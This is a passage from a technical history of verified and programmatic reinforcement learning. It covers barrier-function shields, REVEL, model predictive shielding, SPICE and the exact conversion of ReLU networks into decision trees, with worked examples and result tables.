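Verma and colleagues verified one property of one program, the accelerator controller printed in the paper. The solver Z3 proved in 0.49 seconds that if the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.003, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next. The printed constants imply a tighter bound of about 0.39, even if the program switches at the worst moment between its two PID controllers, which have different target speeds.

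Like the NDPS proofs, this proof covers only the controller. The training loop doesn't enforce safety either. Training improves average performance, projection aims for the program that most closely imitates the trained policy, and neither step rejects unsafe programs. PROPEL still crashed during training, though far less often than DDPG. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced REVEL, which builds on PROPEL by adding a safety proof to the projection step.

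### Later forms of the alternation

The state-machine programs in the earlier parking task came from a related loop, which Inala, Bastani and colleagues published in 2020. As Rajabpour and colleagues describe it, the teacher searches for sequences of actions that earn a high return and stay close to the current program's behaviour. The program then groups these actions into modes, such as "forward and left", and a second search finds the conditions for switching between them. Training was still unreliable even with the teacher kept close to the program. When Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the experiment, the programs solved 26% of the training cases on average, compared with 86% for neural networks.

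Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, kept the alternation but removed the teacher. Their method represents all programs up to a certain size as one weighted mixture. It alternates between improving the constants inside the programs and the weights on their structures, both by policy gradients. Finally, it keeps the most heavily weighted structure and trains its constants further. To make gradient training possible, an if-then-else rule blends its two branches smoothly instead of choosing one. This blending removes the need for projection but makes verification harder, because a smooth blend is no longer piecewise linear. Some of the programs also call neural networks as subroutines. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) similarly optimises the structure and parameters of scheduling programs as two nested problems. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable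 Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train whole decision trees directly with policy gradients.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that projection requires. *S-REINFORCE* (2023) transfers knowledge from a network to a symbolic formula only periodically during training, because finding formulas takes a lot of computation. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) treats the search for a program that approximates a target policy as a reinforcement learning problem and trains a transformer to solve it. On grid-world tasks, the resulting programs were competitive with those of a leading synthesis algorithm and took fewer samples to find. Such a transformer could in principle perform PROPEL's projection step.

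One-shot distillation is still used. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) fits a tree to a large set of a trained network's decisions, then prunes it in stages, measuring the reward after each cut. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* fits one tree per agent to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes. A single fit takes less computation than repeated training, and it works on an existing network. PROPEL trains its own networks and discards each one after imitating it, so it cannot provide evidence about a network that someone else has trained and wants to deploy.

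## Verified programs as run-time shields for neural policies (2019 onwards)

A distilled program that replaces its teacher network loses whatever skill it failed to copy. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, avoided most of this loss by leaving the network in control. Their program takes over only when the network's next action would lead out of a region that a solver has proved safe. The program is easier to find because it has to be safe but not especially good at the task. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear controller could stand up but never learned to walk efficiently, and standing up may be enough for a backup controller.

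Run-time shields for reinforcement learning already existed in 2019, but according to Zhu and colleagues, they either worked only on systems with finitely many states and actions or relied on a reachability method that could handle only about five state variables.

### Invariants and barrier functions

The safe region is an inductive invariant φ, which contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and which the system never leaves while the program is in control. With several variables, the boundary of such a set is usually curved. Zhu and colleagues describe it with a *barrier function*, a polynomial E(s) that is zero or negative inside φ and positive outside. A solver looks for coefficients that satisfy three inequalities:

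E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s

E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s

E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from s to s′

If E starts at or below zero and never increases, it never becomes positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

The last inequality is stricter than necessary. φ would still be an invariant if E rose in places but stayed at or below zero. The strict form makes the search easier because if two functions satisfy all three inequalities, so does their average. The search is then a convex problem. Zhu and colleagues solve it with sum-of-squares optimisation, which Bastani and colleagues used to prove the stability of cart-pole.

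### The pendulum

The main example is an inverted pendulum with two state variables, the tilt η and the angular velocity ω. The tilt starts between −20 and 20 degrees, and the angular velocity between −20 and 20 degrees per second. A state is unsafe if either variable reaches 90 in either direction. The teacher is a neural network that outputs a control action a. The user supplies the sketch a = θ₁η + θ₂ω, and the search has to find θ₁ and θ₂.

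It starts with both constants at zero. In each round, it shifts them slightly in a random direction and by the same amount in the opposite direction, runs both versions in the simulator, and moves towards the one with the better score. The score falls with the squared difference between the program's action and the network's, and it falls by a large fixed amount at every unsafe state. As in DAgger, the states come from the program's own runs. The search found

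a = −12.05η − 5.87ω

which pushes against both the tilt and the motion.

Next, the solver has to find E. Zhu and colleagues allowed all terms up to degree 4, which gives 15 unknown coefficients for two variables. A simplified pendulum needs only degree 2. Suppose a step lasts 0.01 seconds and the dynamics are linear:

η′ = η + 0.01ω

ω′ = ω + 0.01(10η + a)

The term 10η is the pull of gravity, which makes the pendulum fall faster the further it tilts. With the program in control, the bracket becomes −2.05η − 5.87ω. One function that works is

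E = 5η² + ηω + ω² − 7,000

Among the starting states, the first three terms add up to at most 2,800, when both variables are 20, so E is negative. Among the unsafe states, they add up to at least 7,695, when ω is 90 and η is −9, so E is positive. One step changes E by about −0.020η² + 0.0025ηω − 0.104ω². The middle term is too small to outweigh the other two, so E never rises. Any constant from 2,800 to just under 7,695 would also work, but a larger one gives a larger safe region and leaves the network more freedom.

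### When one program is not enough

A failed search for E does not show that the program is unsafe. The program may be safe, but with an invariant that no polynomial of the chosen degree can describe. The solver therefore may have no failing run to offer as a counterexample. Zhu and colleagues use the word for any starting state that no proof covers yet, and their version of *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS) works as follows:

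1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers.
2. Search for a program that imitates the network from all starting states within a distance r of it. At first, r is the full width of the starting region.
3. Search for a barrier function for this program. If there is none, halve r and return to step 2.
4. Store the program with its invariant. If the stored invariants do not yet cover every starting state, return to step 1.

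The Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with state variables x and y, needed two programs. It starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both must stay within 5 of zero. The search first found the program a = 0.39x − 1.41y, but that program's invariant left out the point x = 2.249, y = 2. The search started again from that point and found a = 0.88x − 2.34y. Substituting the corners of the starting box into the two printed polynomials shows that the first invariant covers both left corners and the second covers both right corners.

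The final program checks which invariant contains the current state and applies the matching formula. Each formula keeps the system inside its own invariant, so the system never leaves the union of the two invariants. The program resembles an oblique tree whose boundaries are curved rather than straight.

The loop can run forever, because r has no lower limit, but it finished on every system that Zhu and colleagues tried. It needed three formulas for a stricter pendulum task, in which a tilt beyond 23 degrees was unsafe.

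### The test at each step

During deployment, the shield uses the model to predict the state s′ that the network's action would lead to. If E(s′) ≤ 0, the shield allows the network's action. Otherwise, the program chooses the action.

In the simplified pendulum, suppose η is 20 and ω is 60, which gives E = −200. If the network proposes a = −300, the next state is η = 20.6 and ω = 59, where E is about −182, so the shield allows the action. If the network proposes a = 0, ω rises to 62 and E to about +243. The shield rejects this action because no proof covers what would happen after the resulting state, although that state is itself safe, with neither variable near 90. It instead applies the program's action, −593, which brings ω down to about 56 and E to about −580.

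The combined system is safe by induction. It starts in φ. At each step, it takes either the network's action, which the test has confirmed leads to a state in φ, or the program's action, which has been proven to do so. The argument doesn't depend on how the network chooses its actions, so it would hold even if they were random. For the same reason, the proof gives no information about how the network would behave without the shield.

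The guarantee depends on the model, which is used both in the proof and for the prediction at every step. Zhu and colleagues replaced non-polynomial terms with Taylor approximations and advanced the system in discrete steps with Euler's method, which they note can be inaccurate for highly nonlinear systems. Their proof allows for a bounded disturbance, which can include modelling errors and outside influences such as the curve of a road. They estimate the bounds by fitting a normal distribution to observations, but a normal distribution has no finite bounds, so a rare disturbance could exceed any limit obtained this way.

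Disturbances also complicate the two tests. If a disturbance can push the state in any direction, E cannot satisfy the printed condition that it never rises, because a push away from E's lowest point must raise E. The proof would have to use the weaker condition that E stays at or below zero. The printed run-time test checks a single predicted state, but it would have to check every state that the disturbance could produce.

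### Results on fifteen systems

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In the table, "failures" counts safety violations by the network without a shield, and "interventions" counts the steps, out of five million, at which the program took over. The last two columns give the average number of steps to reach a steady state.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Failures | Formulas in program | Synthesis time | Added running time | Interventions | Shielded network | Program alone |
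|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 2 | 240 × 200 | 0 | 1 | 160 s | 3.37% | 0 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| DC motor | 3 | 240 × 200 | 0 | 1 | 68 s | 2.03% | 0 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Tape | 3 | 240 × 200 | 0 | 1 | 42 s | 2.63% | 0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Magnetic pointer | 3 | 240 × 200 | 0 | 1 | 85 s | 2.92% | 0 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Suspension | 4 | 240 × 200 | 0 | 1 | 41 s | 8.71% | 0 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Blood glucose | 3 | 240 × 200 | 0 | 1 | 168 s | 5.23% | 0 | 2,464 | 2,599 |
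| Data-centre cooling | 3 | 240 × 200 | 0 | 1 | 168 s | 4.69% | 0 | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 300 × 200 | 182 | 2 | 67 s | 6.41% | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum (23°) | 2 | 240 × 200 | 60 | 3 | 1,107 s | 9.65% | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 300 × 200 | 47 | 4 | 998 s | 5.62% | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 300 × 200 | 61 | 1 | 185 s | 4.66% | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 240 × 200 | 36 | 1 | 183 s | 8.65% | 64 | 375.3 | 643.5 |
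| 4-car platoon | 8 | 500 × 400 × 300 | 8 | 4 | 609 s | 3.17% | 8 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 500 × 400 × 300 | 40 | 1 | 1,217 s | 6.05% | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 240 × 200 | 371 | 1 | 618 s | 21.31% | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the shield prevented every failure, but they do not list failure counts with the shield on. The shielded network settled faster than the program alone on every system, and about 3.5 times as fast in the self-driving task. This supports keeping the network in control when performance matters.

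On seven systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The shield still provides a proof of safety for these systems, but increases running time by 2% to 9%. On the oscillator, the hardest case, the shield intervened at 1.9% of steps, and Zhu and colleagues judged that 74% of those interventions prevented an unsafe decision. They attribute the rest to the search's large penalty for unsafe states, which favours safety over imitating the network. In the 8-car platoon, the network often repeated an unsafe action straight after a correction, so the shield had to intervene several times in a row.

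A higher-degree polynomial can describe a larger invariant and so reduce interventions, but it takes longer to find and evaluate. For the self-driving task, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced interventions by only 4%, while the added running time rose from 7% to 27%. For the pendulum, the search at degree 2 found no invariant within two hours. The intervention counts in this experiment are hard to compare with the main results. For the pendulum at degree 4, for instance, the count is 40,542 instead of 65, and the paper does not explain the difference.

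The method needs a neural network to imitate, even though the program it produces is simple. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear pendulum controller directly, with the action limited to between −1 and 1, but failed despite many adjustments to the rewards and learning rates. When they trained the controller to imitate a neural network instead, they quickly found one that stayed within the limit.

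A shield can also adapt an existing network to a changed system if someone updates the model of that system. With a heavier pendulum, the original network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. Building a new shield took 581 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. But when the self-driving car had to avoid an added obstacle, the new shield intervened 108,320 times, more than 2% of all steps, so the network no longer suited the task.

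### REVEL: safety during training

The 2019 method builds its shield after training, so the network can still crash while it learns. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical robot. In REVEL, Anderson and colleagues put a shield in place from the first training step and improved it as the network learned. The controller at any moment consists of a network f, a verified program g and an invariant φ for g:

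apply f(s) if every state that could follow lies in φ; otherwise apply g(s)

A worst-case model determines which states could follow. It returns a set of possible next states instead of a single prediction, so it handles bounded disturbances correctly if the set is large enough.

Training starts from a hand-made program with a proof of safety, and then repeats three steps:

1. Lift: train a network to imitate the current program, and combine it with the program and its invariant.
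2. Update: improve the network with policy gradients. The program and invariant do not change, so the combined controller stays safe.
3. Project: search for a new program that imitates the combined controller and has its own proof of safety.

These steps adapt PROPEL's, and none of them requires verifying a network. Anderson and colleagues report that leading verifiers could not verify even one of their networks within half an hour, which is far too slow for a check inside the training loop.

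The programs are piecewise linear. The projection repeatedly splits one of the program's regions with a plane and fits a new linear controller on each side. To keep these controllers safe, it verifies a box of parameter values, then clips each training step so the parameters stay inside it.

In the one-variable tilting pole example from the start of this history, the next tilt is 1.2θ + u, and the safe interval is −4 to 4. With a controller u = −kθ, the next tilt is (1.2 − k)θ, which stays in the interval whenever k is between 0.2 and 2.2. If imitating the network would move k from 1 to 0.1, the projection clips it to 0.2. For larger systems, the exact safe range is too hard to compute, so the verifier proves that a small box around the current parameter values is safe and computes a new box after every step. It uses abstract interpretation, which tracks a box containing every reachable state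 and usually some unreachable ones. A proof is valid because it covers every reachable state, but the unreachable states can cause the method to reject a safe controller.

Anderson and colleagues extended PROPEL's regret bound. Under similar assumptions, including a convex cost, the average cost of the programs g₁, …, g_T satisfies

E[average of J(g_t) over T rounds] − J(g*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ)

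Here g* is the best program in the class, and σ, ε and β describe gradient noise, projection error and sampling bias, as before. The new term contains ζ, an upper bound on the probability that the shield intervenes, and L, which limits how fast the gradient of the cost can change. When the shield intervenes, the action does not depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. More training rounds do not reduce this term, so if the shield keeps intervening at 5% of steps, 0.05L remains in the bound. The theorem concerns only the cost of the programs, whereas REVEL returns the combined controller. The separate inductive argument establishes safety without the convexity assumption.

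The experiments compared REVEL with three baselines on ten control tasks: DDPG with a penalty for violations; constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep a safety cost below a limit; and a version of REVEL that never updates its shield. The table shows the average number of violations per training run for the two unshielded methods and the time REVEL spent on each type of update.

| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | Network updates | Shield updates |
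|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s |
| Road, 2D | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
| Obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s |
| Obstacle 2 | 96 | 118.6 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
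| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |

REVEL rules out safety violations by construction, provided its worst-case models hold. Its performance was competitive with or better than DDPG's on seven tasks. It outperformed the fixed shield on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. In the cruise control task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible. With the fixed shield, the car slowed down early. DDPG and CPO braked too late and crashed, while REVEL closed the gap faster and still stopped in time.

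The shields add computation and modelling work. On eight of the ten tasks, shield updates took between 74% and 97% of the training time. Anderson and colleagues built each worst-case model by hand from the physics of the task, with linear upper and lower bounds on functions such as sine. Their theory uses invariants that hold forever, but the properties in the experiments covered a bounded time.

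### Small invariants and frequent interventions

A safe shield can still ruin performance if the proved region is small, because the network's actions often lead outside it and the backup takes over even where a better safe action exists. REVEL addresses this by repeatedly improving the backup. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids computing the region in advance. At each step, the method predicts the state that the network's action would lead to and simulates the backup policy from there. If the backup can bring the system to a safe resting state within a fixed number of steps, the network's action goes ahead. For example, a car may continue as long as it could still brake in time. The backup can be any policy, including one trained with reinforcement learning.

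The set of such recoverable states serves as the invariant, but the computer only checks one state at a time. However, a backup designed to stop the system does not help it finish the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to pass through gaps in two rotating circular walls. The basic method kept pushing the robot back from the first gap, and in most runs the robot never got through.

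Their version, DMPS, searches a few steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states, and uses the plain backup if it finds none. The network also trains on these planned actions, so it gradually learns to avoid interventions. Averaged over eight tasks with moving obstacles, DMPS intervened about 21 times per episode and the basic method about 90 times. They also prove that the return lost during recovery shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps planned. With γ = 0.99 and the five steps they used, γⁿ is still 0.95, so the experiments are stronger evidence for DMPS than the theorem is.

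Banerjee and colleagues also compared both methods with REVEL on five tasks without moving obstacles. Neither online method needed any interventions there once trained.

| Task | REVEL interventions per episode | REVEL return | Basic method return | DMPS return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 4.0 | −41.6 | 8.6 | 32.7 |
| Obstacle 2 | 33.8 | 9.3 | −1.8 | 20.2 |
| Mountain car | 4.0 | 11.4 | 85.1 | 81.2 |
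| Road | 0.8 | 9.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Road, 2D | 0.0 | 11.2 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

DMPS beat REVEL on all five, and the basic method beat it on four, although Banerjee and colleagues write that both methods consistently outperform REVEL. The averages come from five random seeds, and REVEL's results varied widely across seeds. On the two-dimensional road, REVEL had no interventions but still earned less than half the return of the others, so frequent interventions cannot fully explain its lower returns.

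These gains depend on a perfect, deterministic model, which is a stronger assumption than REVEL's worst-case bounds. Planning took 0.4 seconds per intervention in unoptimised code, while Zhu and colleagues' controllers acted every 0.01 seconds.

### Shields for unknown dynamics

If no model exists, the system has to learn one from data. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presented SPICE, which learns a one-step model during training. At each step, SPICE approximates the model with a linear function and an error margin, then works backwards from the safety requirement to find which actions are safe.

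In their example, a car has a speed of 0.9 and a speed limit of 1. An acceleration a adds 0.1a to the speed, give or take 0.01. Staying under the limit for two steps in the worst case requires

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

If the car cannot brake, a₁ is at least zero and a₀ can be at most 0.8. When the network outputs a₀ = 1, SPICE applies 0.8, the closest safe value. SPICE changes the network's action as little as possible and, unlike the shields of Zhu and colleagues, has no separate backup program.

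The guarantee is weaker because it covers only a short horizon and holds only with a probability that depends on the model. If each prediction has a probability δ of exceeding the error margin, the system is safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. The first round of training has no protection because there is no model yet.

SPICE was tested on REVEL's ten benchmarks. During training, it had 1,861 safety violations on the second obstacle task, 1,211 on the pendulum and 1,169 in car racing. It never had more violations than CPO on any task, and on mountain car it had 6 compared with CPO's 2,374. A competing method that uses a neural network to predict long-term safety had fewer violations than SPICE on three tasks. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig suggest that SPICE's linear approximation and short horizon may explain this. A learned model like SPICE's does not replace REVEL's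 hand-built bounds in systems where a single violation is unacceptable.

Other methods learn the model in a form that suits formal analysis. Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, express it as symbolic formulas and use them to compute which states the system can reach. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) builds a shield from a simplified, data-driven model of a system with continuous states and proves that the guarantee extends to the real system. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the learner proposes new shields as it gathers data, but each one replaces the current shield only after passing a certification test on separate data.

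### High-dimensional systems

The number of coefficients in a polynomial barrier function grows quickly with the number of state variables and the polynomial's degree. With the 16 variables of the 8-car platoon, there are 153 coefficients at degree 2, 4,845 at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8. The solver of Zhu and colleagues took 173 seconds at degree 2 and 540 at degree 4, and found no barrier function within two hours at degree 8. Their success on an oscillator with 18 variables is also less general than that number suggests, because 16 of the variables belong to a filter that smooths the oscillator's signal.

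*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends shields to hundreds of dimensions by using a family of linear controllers as the backup, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and up to a maximum number of steps. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) replaces the polynomial with a neural network. A verifier checks this learned certificate for a fixed backup policy, using another network to approximate the dynamics. At run time, the shield evaluates the certificate at the predicted next state, which is quick.

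Shielding remains difficult for robots that make and break contact with the ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) tests its shield on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a linear backup controller designed to hold it near a balanced position. The robot stayed safe and earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled it. According to the paper, verifying large enough invariant sets for such systems is an open challenge.

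## Exact conversion of ReLU networks into piecewise-affine maps and trees (2020 onwards)

Exact conversion rewrites a ReLU network as a decision tree that gives the same action in every state, so any property proved for the tree also holds for the network. A shield keeps a system safe, but its proof does not cover the network running without the shield. Bemporad's explicit controllers applied the idea behind exact conversion to model predictive control. In both cases, the number of regions can grow very quickly.

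### Activation patterns

Take a controller with one input x and two ReLU units:

u = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

The *activation pattern* of an input records which units are active and which are inactive. Two units have four patterns:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs with this pattern | Output u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 0 < x ≤ 1 | x |
| Active | Active | x > 1 | x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x |
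| Inactive | Active | None | – |

The fourth pattern is impossible because x would have to be at most 0 and above 1 at the same time.

Every ReLU network, like the pole controller at the start of this history, divides its inputs into regions according to which units are active. The inputs in each region satisfy one linear inequality per unit, so they form a polyhedron. The network is affine on each polyhedron, so the whole network is a piecewise-affine map.

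For this controller, the equivalent tree needs two tests. If x is at most 0, the output is 0. Otherwise, the tree tests whether x is above 1. If so, it outputs 2 − x, and if not, it outputs x.

### Building the tree layer by layer

In 2020, Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, showed that a network with M neurons can implicitly represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Their networks needed a special training procedure. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, gave a direct construction for ordinary fully connected networks and proved that the tree and the network agree on every input. It works as follows:

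1. Start with the first unit of the first hidden layer. Its input is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. The root of the tree tests whether this sum is above zero.
2. On the "yes" branch, record the unit's output as that sum. On the "no" branch, record it as zero. Test the next unit on both branches, and continue to the end of the layer.
3. Each branch now has a formula for every output of the layer. Substitute these formulas into the next layer, so that each of its units also becomes a weighted sum of the original state variables. The sums differ from branch to branch. Test these units in the same way.
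4. After the last hidden layer, substitute into the output layer. If the action is continuous, the result is the leaf's formula. If the network picks the action with the highest output, add tests that compare the outputs in pairs.

Orfanos and Lelis's example has two inputs and three hidden units, which receive

z₁ = −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4

z₂ = 0.2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.6

z₃ = x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2

and the output is −2·ReLU(z₁) − 2.4·ReLU(z₂) + 1.2·ReLU(z₃) + 1.4. (The paper also prints the constant in z₂ as −0.6, but its calculation uses +0.6.) At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, only the third unit is active. The leaf for that pattern has the formula 1.2z₃ + 1.4, or 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84, which gives 3.5, the same as the network.

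The three units produce a tree with eight leaves, but no input reaches the leaf where all three are inactive. For every input, 202z₁ + 107z₂ + 524z₃ equals 612.2, because the terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel. If all three units were inactive, z₁, z₂ and z₃ would each be zero or negative, and the sum could not be positive.

A linear program can find such contradictions. The algorithm in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) runs this check at every node and splits on a unit only if some input that reaches the node makes the unit active and another makes it inactive. Leaving out empty branches does not change the function, so the tree stays exact.

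Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, extended the construction to convolutional and recurrent networks and to any activation function. The extension to any activation function is mostly formal, because a smooth activation such as tanh behaves like a function with infinitely many linear pieces. The equivalent tree is therefore infinitely wide, and Aytekin concedes that it might not be useful. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that the tree is finite for every feedforward ReLU network and identifies finding and storing all the regions as the remaining challenge.

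### Why the tests are oblique

Each unit applies the ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs, so the boundary between active and inactive is a hyperplane that can lie at any angle. The leaves of an axis-aligned tree, however, are boxes. If a controller pushes right when x₁ + x₂ is above zero and left otherwise, a finite number of boxes can follow this diagonal boundary only as a staircase, and some box will always contain states from both sides. The tree is therefore wrong for some states, however many leaves it has. An axis-aligned tree can be exact only if the network's boundaries are parallel to the axes, as they always are with a single input.

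Orfanos and Lelis simplify the tests by adding a penalty on the size of the weights during training (L1 regularisation), which drives many weights to zero and leaves fewer variables in each test. They say this works well for networks with one hidden layer. In deeper layers, each test combines the weights of several earlier units, so the removed variables tend to reappear.

### Counting the regions

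With n units in one hidden layer and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. With two inputs, each unit draws a line across the plane. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so n − 1 earlier lines cut it into at most n segments, and each segment divides one existing region in two. Three lines therefore give at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 regions, which is the number in the example above. The same argument in more dimensions gives the general formula.

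For 64 units and the four state variables of cart-pole, the bound is

1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 = 679,121

There are 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so at most about one in 27 trillion can occur. Aytekin called a tree with 2⁶⁴ branches intractable, but noted that removing contradictory and redundant tests could shrink it without loss.

For deeper networks, Chang and colleagues apply the bound once per layer. Inside each region of the first layer, the units of the second layer are again linear in the state, so they divide that region into at most the same number of pieces. Two layers of 64 units therefore produce at most 679,121², or about 4.6 × 10¹¹, regions. That is far fewer than the 3.4 × 10³⁸ patterns but still too many to store.

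Chang and colleagues prove that the size of their tree grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers when the numbers of inputs, layers and actions are fixed, and they describe the algorithm as computationally practical. The number of inputs sets the exponent of the width. For one layer of 64 units, the bound rises from 679,121 with 4 inputs to about 7 × 10¹⁴ with 16, the number in the 8-car platoon from the work on shields.

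Trained networks may have far fewer regions than the bound allows. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found in a 2019 paper that ReLU networks have surprisingly few activation patterns compared with the maximum. Orfanos and Lelis, who cite that paper, counted the patterns that 32-neuron policies went through in 100 episodes. The counts ranged from about 190 for a simulated swimmer to about 5,000 for a two-legged walker, out of a possible 2³² (4.3 billion).

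The policies visited these patterns, but others may be possible. The pendulum policy visited about 256. If its 32 neurons form a single layer, its three inputs allow at most 5,489 regions. Some of those regions may be irrelevant, because two of the inputs, the cosine and sine of the same angle, cannot vary independently.

Orfanos and Lelis also tried removing every branch that the policy did not reach during its runs. This can shrink a tree considerably, but the result is no longer equivalent to the network. A disturbance could push the system into one of the removed regions, where the pruned tree and the network may act differently. If a proof about the tree must also hold for the network, a branch is safe to remove only if a solver has shown that no input can reach it.

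### Faster proofs on MountainCar and CartPole

Chang and colleagues asked whether the equivalent tree is easier to verify, using networks that choose from a few discrete actions. Such networks are difficult for methods that approximate the set of reachable states, because a small error in the outputs can change which output is largest and so change the action completely.

The experiments used two standard tasks. In MountainCar, a car starts at rest at a position between −0.11 and −0.10 and has to reach 0.5 within a time limit. In CartPole, the cart position and pole angle start between −0.1 and 0, and the pole must be within 12 degrees of upright at the end of the run, which is a weaker requirement than staying up throughout.

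One method encodes all the time steps in a single formula and uses a solver to search for a run that violates the property. The other advances one or two steps at a time, encloses the reachable states in a rectangle, and continues from that rectangle. Like REVEL's boxes, the rectangles can prevent this method from proving a true property, but it takes much less computation than the first.

| Task | Method | Network | Equivalent tree |
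|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Single formula | At most 38 steps | At most 64 steps |
| CartPole | Single formula | At most 10 steps | At most 10 steps |
| MountainCar, 200 steps | Step by step | Baseline | Up to 21 times faster |
| CartPole, 25 steps | Step by step | Baseline | Up to 2 times faster |

The limits in the first two rows are the longest runs that the solver could handle in 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). The MountainCar network in the first row had a single hidden neuron, and its tree had three leaves. Even for a network this small, the tree only raised the limit from 38 steps to 64.

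The step-by-step results are more encouraging, since the tree's advantage grew with the number of network layers and every conversion took less than a minute. But the networks were small. The CartPole examples had one or two hidden layers of eight neurons, and one of the larger MountainCar networks had two layers of 32. Chang and colleagues also ran everything on their own solver, which combines Z3 with the optimisation program Gurobi, and left a fuller comparison with leading verification tools to future work. The factor of 21 is the gain for that solver, and a specialised neural network verifier might gain less or nothing.

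### Where the speed-up comes from

A small network from the same paper shows how conversion can help. It has one hidden unit, z = ReLU(x₁), and three outputs, 0.001, 0 and z. It chooses the action u with the largest output, so it picks action 3 if x₁ is above 0.001 and action 1 otherwise. To describe the network, a solver needs all of these conditions:

- z ≥ x₁ and z ≥ 0
- z = 0 or z = x₁
- u = 3 or z ≤ 0.001
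- u = 1 or z > 0.001

The tree needs only two:

- u = 3 or x₁ ≤ 0.001
- u = 1 or x₁ > 0.001

The conversion removes the extra variable z and the choice between its two values. A network with 64 hidden units would need 64 such variables for every time step. A solver working on the network may also have to rule out the same impossible patterns at each step, whereas the conversion rules them out once.

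Modern verifiers avoid much of this repetition by using *branch and bound*. As *Learning to Split* (2025) describes, this method builds a tree of cases by splitting one ReLU at a time into active and inactive. The tree resembles the one from exact conversion, but the verifier builds only the part it needs for one question. It first replaces the undecided ReLUs with simpler approximate bounds. If the property holds under these bounds, no split is needed. If the bounds allow a counterexample that turns out to be false, the verifier splits another ReLU and tries again.

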